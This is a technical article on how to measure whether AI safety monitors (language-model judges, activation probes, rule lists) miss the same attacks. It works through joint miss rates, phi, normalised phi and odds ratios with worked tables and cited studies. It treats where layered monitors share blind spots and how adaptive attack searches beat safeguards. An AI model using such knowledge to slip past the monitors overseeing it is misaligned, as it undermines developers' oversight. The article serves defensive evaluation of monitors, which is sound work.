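# Measuring how often AI safety monitors miss the same attacks, using catch-or-miss records

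## What is being counted when two monitors miss the same attack?

An AI safety monitor is a program that watches an AI system and flags activity that looks dangerous, so that the developer can block it or pass it to a person. Some monitors, often called judges, are language models that read the watched system's inputs and outputs. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the watched model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second language model adds cost and delay to each check, while a probe reuses computation that the watched model has already done. A plain list of forbidden text patterns is also a monitor, and it takes very little computation to run.

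Developers seldom rely on one monitor alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give the usual reasoning in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*: "if one detector misses, another may catch." This approach, called defence in depth, works only to the extent that the monitors miss different attacks. Dung and Mai (2025) discuss alignment techniques in general in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, and point out that if all the layers had exactly the same failure modes, the extra ones would add no protection. Real monitors presumably fall somewhere between that and complete independence. To find out where, a tester runs them on the same attacks and looks at which ones each monitor missed.

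### From scores to catches and misses

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score becomes a flag, usually by fixing how much harmless traffic the monitor may flag. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless agent transcripts. At that setting it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language-model monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used a stricter setting for several of its classifiers, which flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chat conversations.

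Once the threshold is set, each monitor's result on each attack is one bit, coded 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. An attack here means any test item that a monitor ought to flag, and a miss means that the monitor passed it. Keeping only this bit is reasonable because the deployed system acts on the flag and not on the score. Scores from a probe and from a judge also have no common scale, and a list of text patterns may have no score at all. But the record doesn't show whether a monitor missed an attack narrowly or by a wide margin, and a different threshold would have given a different record.

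The tester also has to decide how to count answers that are neither a catch nor a miss. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested one set of text rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might take. Each monitor could answer allow, warn, block or review, where "review" hands the case to a human. One judge answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Its miss rate on those 560 actions is 1.4% if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. Either choice can be right, depending on whether a human is really there to pick up the case, but the tester has to choose before computing anything and report the choice.

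### Why harmless items stay out of the count

Monitors can also flag harmless actions. These false alarms matter a great deal to users, but they occur on different items from misses and combine differently across monitors. If one flag is enough to stop an action, an attack gets through only when every monitor misses it, while a harmless action is stopped when any monitor flags it. Yang therefore counts misses on the 560 actions labelled "block" and false alarms on the 379 labelled "allow", and leaves the 180 labelled "warn" out of both counts.

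Pooling attacks with harmless items can make unrelated misses look related. Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks independently, so that both miss about 10 of the same attacks. Now add 9,000 harmless items that both monitors handle correctly. Each monitor's error rate drops to 1%, so we would expect about one joint error by chance in the 10,000 items, but there are still about 10. The monitors now seem to fail together ten times as often as they should, only because all their errors are on attacks.

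Medical statisticians met the same problem with pairs of diagnostic tests, and they define the dependence between two tests separately for people with the disease and people without it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among patients with cancer, though there were only ten of them, and 0.48 among those without. The test caught nine of the ten cancers. If the two rounds had been independent, a patient with cancer would have had a 99% chance of at least one positive result. The actual figure was 90%, because the second round missed the same patient as the first.

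The two monitors must also see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed show how easily an experiment can break this rule. A tester attacks each defence in turn, rewriting the prompt for each one, and then compares the lists of harmful requests that got through. A judge might have caught the prompt that got past a filter for odd-looking text, so the two lists can match perfectly even if no single prompt beats both defences. The lists are useful for identifying vulnerable requests, but they do not record joint misses.

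Logs from a live system can have the same gap. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a second classifier that uses more. The second classifier never runs on attacks that the first one misses, so the logs can't be used to count the attacks that both would miss. To measure overlap, a tester has to run both monitors on every attack, even if the deployed system would run only one.

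### The 2×2 table

Suppose then that a tester runs monitors A and B on the same 1,000 attacks. A misses 100, B misses 100, and 40 attacks are on both lists. Every attack falls into one of four cells:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A misses** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **A catches** | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The table's margins give each monitor's miss rate, which is 100 out of 1,000 test attacks, or 10%. This rate does not depend on how common attacks are in real traffic. The top left cell gives the joint miss rate, which is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) notes that research on combining classifiers has long used the same quantity under the name "double-fault" measure.

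Is 4% a lot? That depends on what chance alone would give. If A's misses carried no information about B's, then B would miss 10% of the attacks that A misses, just as it misses 10% of all attacks. That makes 10 attacks out of 1,000. In general the independence baseline is the product of the two miss rates:

$$p_A \times p_B = 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

The observed joint miss rate is 4 times this baseline, a multiple Yang calls the coupling ratio. Subtracting the baseline instead gives an excess of 3 percentage points, which means both monitors missed 30 more attacks than the 10 expected by chance.

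Reading along the table's rows, we see that B misses 40 of the 100 attacks that A misses (40%) and 60 of the 900 that A catches (6.7%). The 40% figure directly measures the value of adding B. With A alone, 100 attacks get through, and adding B reduces that to 40. B is therefore worth having, but a developer who assumed independence and multiplied the two miss rates would expect only 10 attacks to get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that correlation reduces the gain from a second layer but doesn't eliminate it, as long as that layer catches anything the first one lets through.

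The joint miss rate is the failure rate of a stack only when one monitor's flag is enough to stop an attack, which is assumed throughout. In a cascade where the second monitor has to confirm the first monitor's flag, an attack gets through if either monitor misses it. In the table, that means 40 + 60 + 60 = 160 attacks get through. If the misses were independent, 190 would, so the overlap helps in a cascade like this.

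The example's round numbers are close to real ones. Two of the judges in Yang's study each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked (counting a review as a catch). If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time (29 of 560). The rule list missed 13.4% and the judge paired with it missed 10.5%, so independence would predict a joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the observed rate was 1.3%. That is only seven actions, too few to establish independence, and Yang claims only that the data revealed no coupling. The difference between the two pairs is plausible, because the rules match patterns in an action's text, while the judges are language models that assess the action as a whole. Similarly, in epidemiology, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* treats independence between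 two tests as tenable only if they rest on different biology, such as inspecting tissue by eye and detecting a pathogen's genetic material.

### How far the miss rates limit the overlap

Two monitors cannot overlap by just any amount. They cannot jointly miss more attacks than the better of them misses alone. At the other end, if their miss rates add up to more than 100%, there are not enough attacks to keep the two sets of misses apart, and some overlap is unavoidable. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

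$$\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1) \;\le\; \text{joint miss rate} \;\le\; \min(p_A,\, p_B)$$

The joint miss rate for A and B could be anywhere from 0, where B catches everything A misses, to 10%, where both miss the same 100 attacks and B adds nothing. The independence baseline of 1% is near the bottom of this range, as is typical when miss rates are low, so the joint miss rate can be far above the baseline but only slightly below it. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with error rates of 10% and 5%, where the joint error rate is 0.5% under independence and can be at most 5%. The maximum is ten times the independence rate, even though each monitor's accuracy is the same in both cases.

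The lower bound is usually zero for good monitors but above zero for bad ones. Two monitors that miss 60% and 70% of attacks must both miss at least 30% of them, however little the monitors have in common. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of language models whether claims were true and counted the false claims that both accepted, which correspond to joint misses. The models accepted claims so readily that, in just over half of the pairs, their error rates alone guaranteed some shared errors.

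The same joint miss rate can reflect different degrees of overlap, because its limits depend on the monitors' individual miss rates. A joint miss rate of 4% is a partial overlap for A and B, but if B missed only 4% of attacks, A would miss every attack that B missed. The ratio to the baseline has the same problem because it can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two miss rates. The maximum is 10 for A and B, but only 2 for two monitors that each miss half of all attacks. A ratio of 2 would therefore mean fairly mild overlap for A and B but complete overlap for the other pair.

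### Three purposes, and why one number may not serve them all

Someone who wants to know how many attacks will get past both monitors needs the joint miss rate. This rate needs no correction for the monitors' individual miss rates, because an attack that gets through does the same harm whether the monitors share a blind spot or are simply inaccurate. However, the test attacks may not resemble real ones. The rule list in Yang's study missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in one collection and 52.9% in another, which covered areas such as cloud identity that the rules did not target. Attackers may also adapt to the defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a complete stack of defences and compared the result with an estimate based on each defence separately. Wherever they had enough data to tell, the estimate was too low.

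Repairing a stack is different because it requires knowing why the misses overlap. The 40 joint misses may be attacks that almost any monitor would find hard, or A and B may share a weakness that other monitors lack, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar examples. Replacing B with a different kind of monitor makes sense in the second case but may achieve very little in the first. Either explanation can produce exactly 40, 60, 60 and 840, so no statistic computed from those four cells alone can distinguish between them. Doing so requires other monitors' records on the same attacks and some model of how hard each attack is.

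The joint miss rate can mislead when we compare pairs of monitors, for example to see whether two judges fail more alike than a judge and a probe. Gorbett and colleagues replaced models' text answers with probes on the same models' activations. At matched rates of saying "true", the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. This happened mostly because the probes were more accurate. The share expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the excess over it barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.7 percentage points. A developer would therefore have good reason to choose the probes for their accuracy, but not for more independent errors. Comparing pairs whose miss rates differ requires a measure of dependence that doesn't shift with the miss rates, and the usual first candidate is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the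 two columns of zeros and ones.

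## What does the phi coefficient measure, and what limits its size?

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of two miss records, and machine-learning papers often call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. A tester can compute it by applying a spreadsheet's standard correlation function to the two records. Phi is 0 when the misses are independent, positive when the monitors share more misses than expected by chance, and negative when they share fewer.

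Pearson's formula divides the covariance of two columns by the product of their standard deviations. With zeros and ones, each part reduces to something already in the 2×2 table. The average of a monitor's column is its miss rate. Multiplying the columns row by row gives 1 only on attacks that both monitors miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate, written $p_{AB}$ below. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, which is the joint miss rate minus the independence baseline. A column in which a share $p$ of the entries are 1 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Putting these together:

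$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Monitors A and B from the running example each miss 10% of attacks and jointly miss 4%. The numerator is 0.03, each standard deviation is 0.3, and phi is 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33. The four counts give the same answer directly:

$$\phi = \frac{40 \times 840 - 60 \times 60}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 100 \times 900}} = \frac{30{,}000}{90{,}000} = 0.33$$

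*smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing correlation measures automatically, proves that the two formulas always give the same value. It also notes that phi is undefined if either column is constant, because the denominator is then zero. Phi therefore can't be calculated between a monitor that caught every test attack and any other monitor, and a tester shouldn't record it as zero.

When two monitors have the same miss rate, phi equals the difference between B's miss rate on the attacks A misses and its miss rate on those A catches. Here those rates are 40% and 6.7%, so phi is 0.33. When the monitors' overall miss rates differ, the difference depends on which monitor's miss rate is compared, and phi is the geometric mean of the two possible differences (the square root of their product). For the two judges in Yang's study that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, phi is about 0.43. For the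 rule list and the judge paired with it, phi is about −0.02.

### From phi back to the joint miss rate

Rearranging the definition gives the joint miss rate in terms of phi:

$$p_{AB} = p_A\,p_B + \phi\,\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the same equation for two layered safeguards that see the same inputs. It is an identity, so it holds exactly for any 2×2 table and requires no assumptions about how the monitors work. The first term is the independence baseline, and the second is the extra overlap, which depends on both phi and the miss rates. In the running example, the two terms are 1% and 3%.

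*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) gives figures for two real AI agents that triaged 82,332 cases. The agents were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of them, and phi was 0.612. These figures cover every kind of error, not only misses. If the errors were independent, both agents would be wrong on 3.8% of cases. The square-root term in the identity is 0.157, so the identity gives 3.8% + 0.612 × 15.7% = 13.4%, which matches the rate at which both were wrong. A reader can always rebuild the whole table this way from two miss rates and phi.

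The identity also shows that even a small phi can greatly increase the joint miss rate. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, they would both miss 1% if their misses were independent. A phi of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 9% = 0.9 percentage points, nearly doubling the joint miss rate to 1.9%.

Phi predicts joint misses well as long as the miss rates stay where they were in the test. A developer who expects a new batch of similar attacks, with the same thresholds, can put the measured phi into the identity. Doing this after changing the thresholds is riskier. If A and B now each miss 5%, a phi of 0.33 would predict a joint miss rate of 1.8%. But phi may have changed, since it depends on which attacks the monitors still miss, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%.

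### Accuracy and correlation in 498 comparisons

Gorbett and colleagues used this identity to conclude that probes share fewer errors than text outputs mainly because the probes are more accurate. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of claims with known answers. The claims included short factual statements, answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, and statements about the sentiment of film reviews. Not every model had results for the film reviews, which left 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

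They measured the probability each model gave to "Yes" in its text output when asked whether the claim was true, and they also applied linear probes to its final-layer activations. They built two types of probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a standard logistic regression to the same activations.

The text outputs said "true" far more often than the probes did. At the models' own thresholds, both outputs in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. Comparing that figure with the probes' would mostly have measured willingness to say yes, so the researchers moved each output's threshold until it said "true" as often as the probe it was compared with. The identity then splits the joint miss rates as follows, in percent of false claims:

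| | Joint miss rate | Independence term | Correlation term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 13.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Mass-mean probes | 9.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Outputs, matched to logistic probes | 14.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Logistic probes | 8.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

With logistic probes too, the improvement is in the independence term. Phi averaged 0.25 for the outputs and 0.28 for the mass-mean probes, a difference small enough to be chance. For the logistic probes it was higher than for the matched outputs by 0.12, which is too much to put down to chance, and yet they had the lowest joint miss rate in the table. A developer who chose between them by phi would have chosen the worse pair. (The two logistic probes in a pair learned from the same labelled claims, which accounts for some of their correlation. Training them on separate halves lowered phi by 0.043 and left the joint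 miss rate unchanged.)

The results differed greatly between datasets, which the average does not show. Mass-mean probes cut the joint miss rate on the misconception questions from 21.0% to 10.2%, but made no clear difference on the short factual statements.

Developers often hope that monitors from different companies or model families will make independent errors. In this study, pairing models across families lowered phi from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 with logistic probes. The joint miss rate changed much less. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with logistic probes, though that rise could easily be chance.

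Part of the reason is that two of the five families in the sample contained only one model each. Those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison with the three larger families. With mass-mean probes, phi still fell from 0.36 for same-family pairs to 0.30 for cross-family pairs, and the joint miss rate again fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the joint miss rate was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. When they also required the two models to be of similar size, only 72 comparisons remained and the fall in phi was no longer distinguishable from chance.

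The identity explains why a real fall in phi had so little effect. The mass-mean probes in these three families had error rates of about 21%, which makes the square root in the identity about 0.17. A fall of 0.07 in phi therefore lowers the joint miss rate by 0.07 × 0.17, or a little over one percentage point. The measured correlation term fell by about that much, from 4.9% to 3.8%. Joint miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer has far more to gain from finding a good pair than from requiring the pair to span two families. The least correlated pair can even be a poor choice. On the short factual statements, that pair jointly missed 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its members were weaker.

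The finding that accuracy matters more than diversity could well be reversed for accurate safety monitors. It comes from readers that missed around a fifth of false claims, and the balance between the independence and correlation terms depends heavily on the miss rate. With miss rates of 20% and a phi of 0.28, the two terms are roughly equal, at 4.0% and 4.5%. With miss rates of 5% and the same phi, they would be 0.25% and 1.3%, and correlation would account for more than four-fifths of the joint misses, though phi might not stay at 0.28.

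The task was also much simpler than monitoring. The models judged fixed claims in a single word without reasoning first, nobody was trying to deceive them, and none of the claims came from an AI system being monitored. The researchers suspect that errors may be more correlated when models judge another model's output. The probes had labelled training data and the text outputs had none, so a developer can use the comparison to choose which of the two to deploy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading activations. Because the 498 comparisons reuse the same 15 models and the same claims, they provide much less information than 498 separate experiments would.

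Calculating all of these figures requires knowing which claims are false, but the same study also gives a lower bound on joint misses that doesn't. The tester pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. With the thresholds matched to the probes', this check found between 30% and 78% of the outputs' joint misses, depending on the dataset. It can't find cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. It would also be hard to apply to attacks, since an attack has no ready-made opposite.

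### Why unequal miss rates cap phi

Phi can equal 1 only if the two monitors miss exactly the same attacks, which requires them to have the same miss rate. Suppose monitor A misses 20 of 1,000 attacks (2%) and monitor B misses 200 (20%), and that B misses every attack that A misses:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A misses** | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **A catches** | 180 | 800 | 980 |
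| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The overlap is as large as it can be, and adding B to A stops no further attacks. Yet phi is only 0.29, lower than the 0.33 of the running example, where the second monitor stopped 60 of the 100 attacks that got past the first. Ranking the two pairs by phi would make the pair with the useless second monitor look more independent.

The general limit comes from putting the largest possible joint miss rate into the definition of phi. That rate is the smaller of the two miss rates. If A is the stronger monitor, it is $p_A$, and the numerator becomes $p_A - p_A p_B = p_A(1-p_B)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations and cancelling leaves

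$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A\,(1-p_B)}{p_B\,(1-p_A)}}$$

For miss rates of 2% and 20% this is $\sqrt{0.016/0.196}$, or 0.29. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives the same formula and confirms that the limit is 1 only when the two rates are equal. When both rates are low, the limit is close to the square root of their ratio, so a fourfold gap caps phi at about one half. For a monitor that misses 2% of attacks, the limits are:

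| Other monitor's miss rate | Largest possible phi |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.14 |

Phi also has a lower limit, which is close to zero for monitors that miss few attacks. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks have a phi of −0.11 even if they never miss the same one. A phi slightly below zero may therefore be close to the best possible result.

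Psychologists found the same limit in exam questions, whose correlations across test-takers behave like those of monitors across attacks. Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, observed that the more two questions differ in difficulty, the lower their largest possible correlation. He added that a test with many levels of difficulty produces a more complicated pattern of correlations. This effect can mislead a developer who computes phi for every pair in a panel of ten monitors and looks for groups that fail together. Phi can be high only when two monitors have similar miss rates, so the groups may only sort the monitors by miss rate.

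Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, found this pattern in a survey of drug use among young Americans. Phi was relatively large for pairs of drugs with similar numbers of users, such as methamphetamine and heroin, which about 1% of respondents had tried. It was tiny for alcohol and methamphetamine. About 60% had drunk alcohol, and with rates of 60% and 1%, phi can't exceed about 0.08, even if every methamphetamine user had also drunk alcohol. Pohle et al. conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, which differs from how strongly one depends on the other.

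### Dividing phi by its maximum

The obvious repair is to divide phi by the largest value the miss rates allow. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that phi is not comparable across pairs with different rates unless it is normalised, and Gorbett and colleagues report this ratio next to phi itself. The square roots cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\phi}{\phi_{\max}} = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\min(p_A, p_B) - p_A\,p_B}$$

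The result is the share of the distance from independence to complete overlap that the pair has covered. It is 1 for the pair with miss rates of 2% and 20%, and it stays at 0.33 for the running example, where the rates are equal and the maximum is already 1. (If phi is negative, the divisor has to be the lower limit instead.)

Normalised phi is also the proportion by which the weaker monitor's catch rate drops on attacks that the stronger one misses. In the running example, B catches 90% of all attacks but only 60% of those that A misses, a drop of one third.

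Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, proves that the ratio equals both Loevinger's H, a statistic that test designers use to select questions, and Cohen's kappa divided by its own maximum. When the dependence is positive, the ratio also equals Cole's coefficient, which comes from ecology.

Whether the correction is appropriate depends on what counts as perfect association. Warrens gives the example of two raters judging whether people have some trait. If one rater finds the trait more often, the two disagree, so a measure of agreement shouldn't reach 1. But for an ecologist who asks whether one species lives only where another does, the measure should reach 1 whenever that is true, even if the second species is far more widespread. A developer deciding whether to add a monitor is closer to the ecologist, because a new monitor is useless if it misses everything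 the existing one misses, no matter how many other attacks it misses.

That applies only to adding the weaker monitor. In the 2% and 20% example, normalised phi is 1, but adding A to B would catch 180 of B's 200 misses. A high value is no reason to discard both monitors or the stronger one. Normalised phi also doesn't measure how many attacks get past both monitors, since pairs with very different joint miss rates can have the same value.

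Normalising phi did not change the conclusion of the comparison between outputs and probes. Normalised phi averaged 0.34 for the outputs and 0.36 for the mass-mean probes.

The corrected figure can also depend on very few attacks. If B had caught just one of the 20 attacks that A missed, normalised phi would have dropped from 1 to 0.94, and catching four would have lowered it to 0.75. Pohle and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty with records of 357 people from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in the 1890s. The phi between vaccination and recovery was 0.23, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.30. Cole's coefficient was 0.83, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.96. They caution that phi's narrower interval is no advantage, because the limit on phi shrinks both the estimate and the interval. They also show that Cole's coefficient tends to be somewhat too high when the two true rates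 are equal, because the formula divides by the smaller of two noisy estimates.

The correction allows for a difference between the two miss rates but not for their overall level, a deeper problem that would remain even with unlimited data. If both monitors miss 10% of attacks, or both miss 50%, the maximum is 1 and the correction leaves phi unchanged. Two monitors that each miss 50% of attacks and jointly miss a third of them have a phi of 0.33, the same as in the running example, with or without the correction. But in the running example B is six times as likely to miss an attack that A missed as one that A caught, while in the new pair it is only twice as likely. Pohle and colleagues also examine Yule's Q, which they and Warrens accept as reaching 1 at complete overlap whatever the miss rates. Q is 0.81 for the running example and 0.60 for the new pair. It is a rescaled odds ratio, and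 the odds ratio treats the level of the miss rates quite differently from phi.

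## What does the odds ratio hold constant?

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the running example, monitor B misses 40 and catches 60 of the attacks that A misses, so its odds of a miss there are 40 to 60, or 0.67. On the attacks that A catches, its odds are 60 to 840, or 0.071. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second. Write $a$ for the number of attacks that both monitors miss, $b$ for those only A misses, $c$ for those only B misses and $d$ for those both catch. Then

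$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{a\,d}{b\,c} = \frac{40 \times 840}{60 \times 60} = 9.3$$

The odds ratio is 1 when two monitors' misses are independent, and between 0 and 1 when they share fewer misses than chance predicts. Of the two pairs from Yang's study, the two judges have a ratio of about 15, and the rule list and a judge have a ratio of about 0.86. Swapping the two monitors doesn't change the ratio.

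B is six times as likely to miss an attack when A misses it as when A catches it (40% against 6.7%), even though the odds ratio is 9.3. The two figures are close only when B rarely misses in either group.

### The logarithm, Q and Y

The odds ratio has a lopsided scale. A ratio of 0.11 is as far below independence as 9.3 is above it, since 0.11 is 1 divided by 9.3, but it looks much closer to 1. Statisticians therefore often use the natural logarithm, which is 2.23 for the running example, −2.23 for its mirror image and 0 for independence. The statistician Udny Yule instead squeezed the odds ratio into the range from −1 to 1, in two ways:

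$$Q = \frac{\text{OR} - 1}{\text{OR} + 1}, \qquad Y = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}} - 1}{\sqrt{\text{OR}} + 1}$$

For the running example, Q is 0.81 and Y is 0.51. Both always rank pairs of monitors in the same order as the odds ratio, so the two values differ only in scale. Comparing one pair's Q with another pair's Y or phi would be a mistake.

Machine-learning researchers use Q to judge whether classifiers make different errors. *A Comparative Analysis of Ensemble Classifiers* (2013) converts Q into a diversity score, $1 - |Q|$, where 1 means maximum diversity. That score would be a poor guide for choosing monitors, because two monitors that never miss the same attack have a Q of −1 and therefore a diversity of 0, the same as two monitors whose misses overlap completely.

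The same study found little practical difference between Q and other measures. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) leaves Q and the ordinary correlation (phi) out of its audit of language-model ensembles, citing an earlier finding that such measures are strongly correlated. We would expect this when the classifiers have similar error rates, because at fixed error rates Q and phi both rise with the number of shared errors, but the two can disagree when the rates differ.

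### Re-weighting the test set

Suppose a tester wants more evidence about A's weak spot and doubles the number of attacks that A misses, drawing the new ones at random from the same source. B should miss 40% of the new attacks too, so the table becomes:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A misses** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **A catches** | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| **Total** | 140 | 960 | 1,100 |

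The odds ratio is still 9.3, because doubling the top row doubles both $a$ and $b$, and the factor cancels. Multiplying a column by a constant also leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Phi rises from 0.33 to 0.39, while the ratio of the joint miss rate to the independence baseline falls from 4 to 3.1. A tester would see dependence grow when measured by phi and shrink when measured by the ratio to baseline, though neither monitor has changed.

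Larger shifts in the sample move phi further. In each row below, B misses 40% of the attacks that A misses and 6.7% of those that A catches:

| Share of test attacks that A misses | Joint miss rate | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.13 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.33 | 9.3 |
| 33% | 13% | 0.41 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.39 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 36% | 0.21 | 9.3 |

*On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (Yule, 1912) makes the same argument about a hospital that tries a new remedy on a few patients, then on more, and finally on nearly all. If the death rates among treated and untreated patients don't change, Yule thought, a measure of association between treatment and recovery shouldn't change either. Phi would rise and then fall as the hospital treated a larger share of its patients.

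Yule's real data came from smallpox epidemics, in which both the share of vaccinated patients and the death rate varied from place to place. At Leicester only 6% of patients died, compared with 16% at two London hospitals, Homerton and Fulham. Phi for vaccination and recovery was much lower at Leicester. Yule then multiplied the rows and columns of each table until its totals had the same proportions as those at Sheffield, and the order reversed:

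| Epidemic | Phi | Phi after rescaling | Odds ratio | Q | Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sheffield | 0.48 | 0.48 | 19.5 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Leicester | 0.23 | 0.41 | 13.5 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Homerton and Fulham | 0.41 | 0.34 | 9.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Whether a measure should ignore both row and column totals depends on the application. *Size Invariant Measures of Association* (Negri and Sprumont, 2014) points out that a hospital chooses how many patients to treat but not how many die, which justifies ignoring only one set of totals. The case for ignoring both is stronger with two monitors, because a tester can over-sample the misses of either one.

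### Why only the odds ratio will do

Any measure that stays the same under every such multiplication must be a function of the odds ratio. Negri and Sprumont credit this result to Edwards (1963) and Goodman (1965). *Comparing Measures of Association in 2×2 Probability Tables* (Hasenclever and Scholz, 2016) gives a short proof. The proof begins by rescaling the rows and columns of any table with no empty cells until each monitor misses exactly half the attacks. In the running example, this means multiplying the row of attacks that A catches by 0.218, then the column of attacks that B catches by the same number. Scaled back up to 1,000 attacks, the cells are 377, 123, 123 and 377.

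Every table with an odds ratio of 9.3 can be rescaled to this same table, because the two diagonal cells must be equal, as must the other two, and the odds ratio then fixes their sizes. A measure that rescaling doesn't affect therefore has the same value for all these tables, so it can depend only on the odds ratio. The log odds ratio, Q and Y are such measures, but rescaling can change phi.

The rescaled table also gives Y a simple meaning, which is why Yule came to prefer it to Q. Y is the phi coefficient that the pair would have if each monitor missed half the attacks and the odds ratio stayed the same. Y therefore differs between two pairs that have the same phi. It is 0.51 for the running example and 0.33 for the pair in which each monitor misses half the attacks and both miss a third.

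This result depends on the table being small. Negri and Sprumont also require a measure to rise whenever cases move, with all totals fixed, from cells that have fewer cases than independence predicts to cells that have more. They prove that in tables with four or more rows, no continuous measure can meet this requirement and also be unaffected by the row totals. A tester who kept the four possible answers from Yang's monitors as separate categories would face this conflict. The odds ratio meets both requirements when the records contain only catches and misses.

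### Changes that re-weighting doesn't cover

The odds ratio holds steady only if the tester adds or removes attacks at random within a row or column. Suppose the tester adds 100 attacks that A misses, all of one type, such as encoded text that B reads easily. B catches all of them, so the cells become 40, 160, 60 and 840. The odds ratio falls to 3.5 because the mix of attack types among A's misses has changed, although the monitors have not.

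Selecting attacks by both monitors' results at once is worse, because it scales a single cell of the table and so changes the odds ratio. For example, a tester might discard attacks that both monitors catch because they seem too easy. Discarding half of them cuts the odds ratio from 9.3 to 4.7. If only a tenth remain, it falls to 0.93, and the dependence seems to have disappeared. Collecting extra attacks that both monitors miss raises the odds ratio instead. A test set already filtered against the monitors under study is therefore a poor basis for any of these measures, including the odds ratio.

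Automated attack searches cause a subtler version of the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored each safeguard on prompts that a search had produced against the others. A search writes new prompts to beat its target, and these may differ in kind from the prompts the target ordinarily misses. Other safeguards may therefore miss them at a different rate, which could change the odds ratio even though over-sampling the target's ordinary misses would not.

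### From the odds ratio back to joint misses

The odds ratio alone gives no indication of how often both monitors miss. A developer also needs the two miss rates. Expressing all four cells in terms of the joint miss rate $p_{AB}$ and the two miss rates turns the definition of the odds ratio into

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{AB}\,(1 - p_A - p_B + p_{AB})}{(p_A - p_{AB})(p_B - p_{AB})}$$

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in $p_{AB}$:

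$$(\text{OR}-1)\,p_{AB}^2 - S\,p_{AB} + \text{OR}\,p_A p_B = 0, \qquad S = 1 + (\text{OR}-1)(p_A+p_B)$$

Unless the odds ratio is exactly 1, where the answer is simply the independence baseline, the solution is

$$p_{AB} = \frac{S - \sqrt{S^2 - 4\,\text{OR}\,(\text{OR}-1)\,p_A p_B}}{2\,(\text{OR}-1)}$$

For the running example, $S$ is 2.667 and the square root is 2, so the joint miss rate is 0.667 / 16.67 = 4%, as expected. The equation's other root is 28%, which is impossible for monitors that each miss only 10%.

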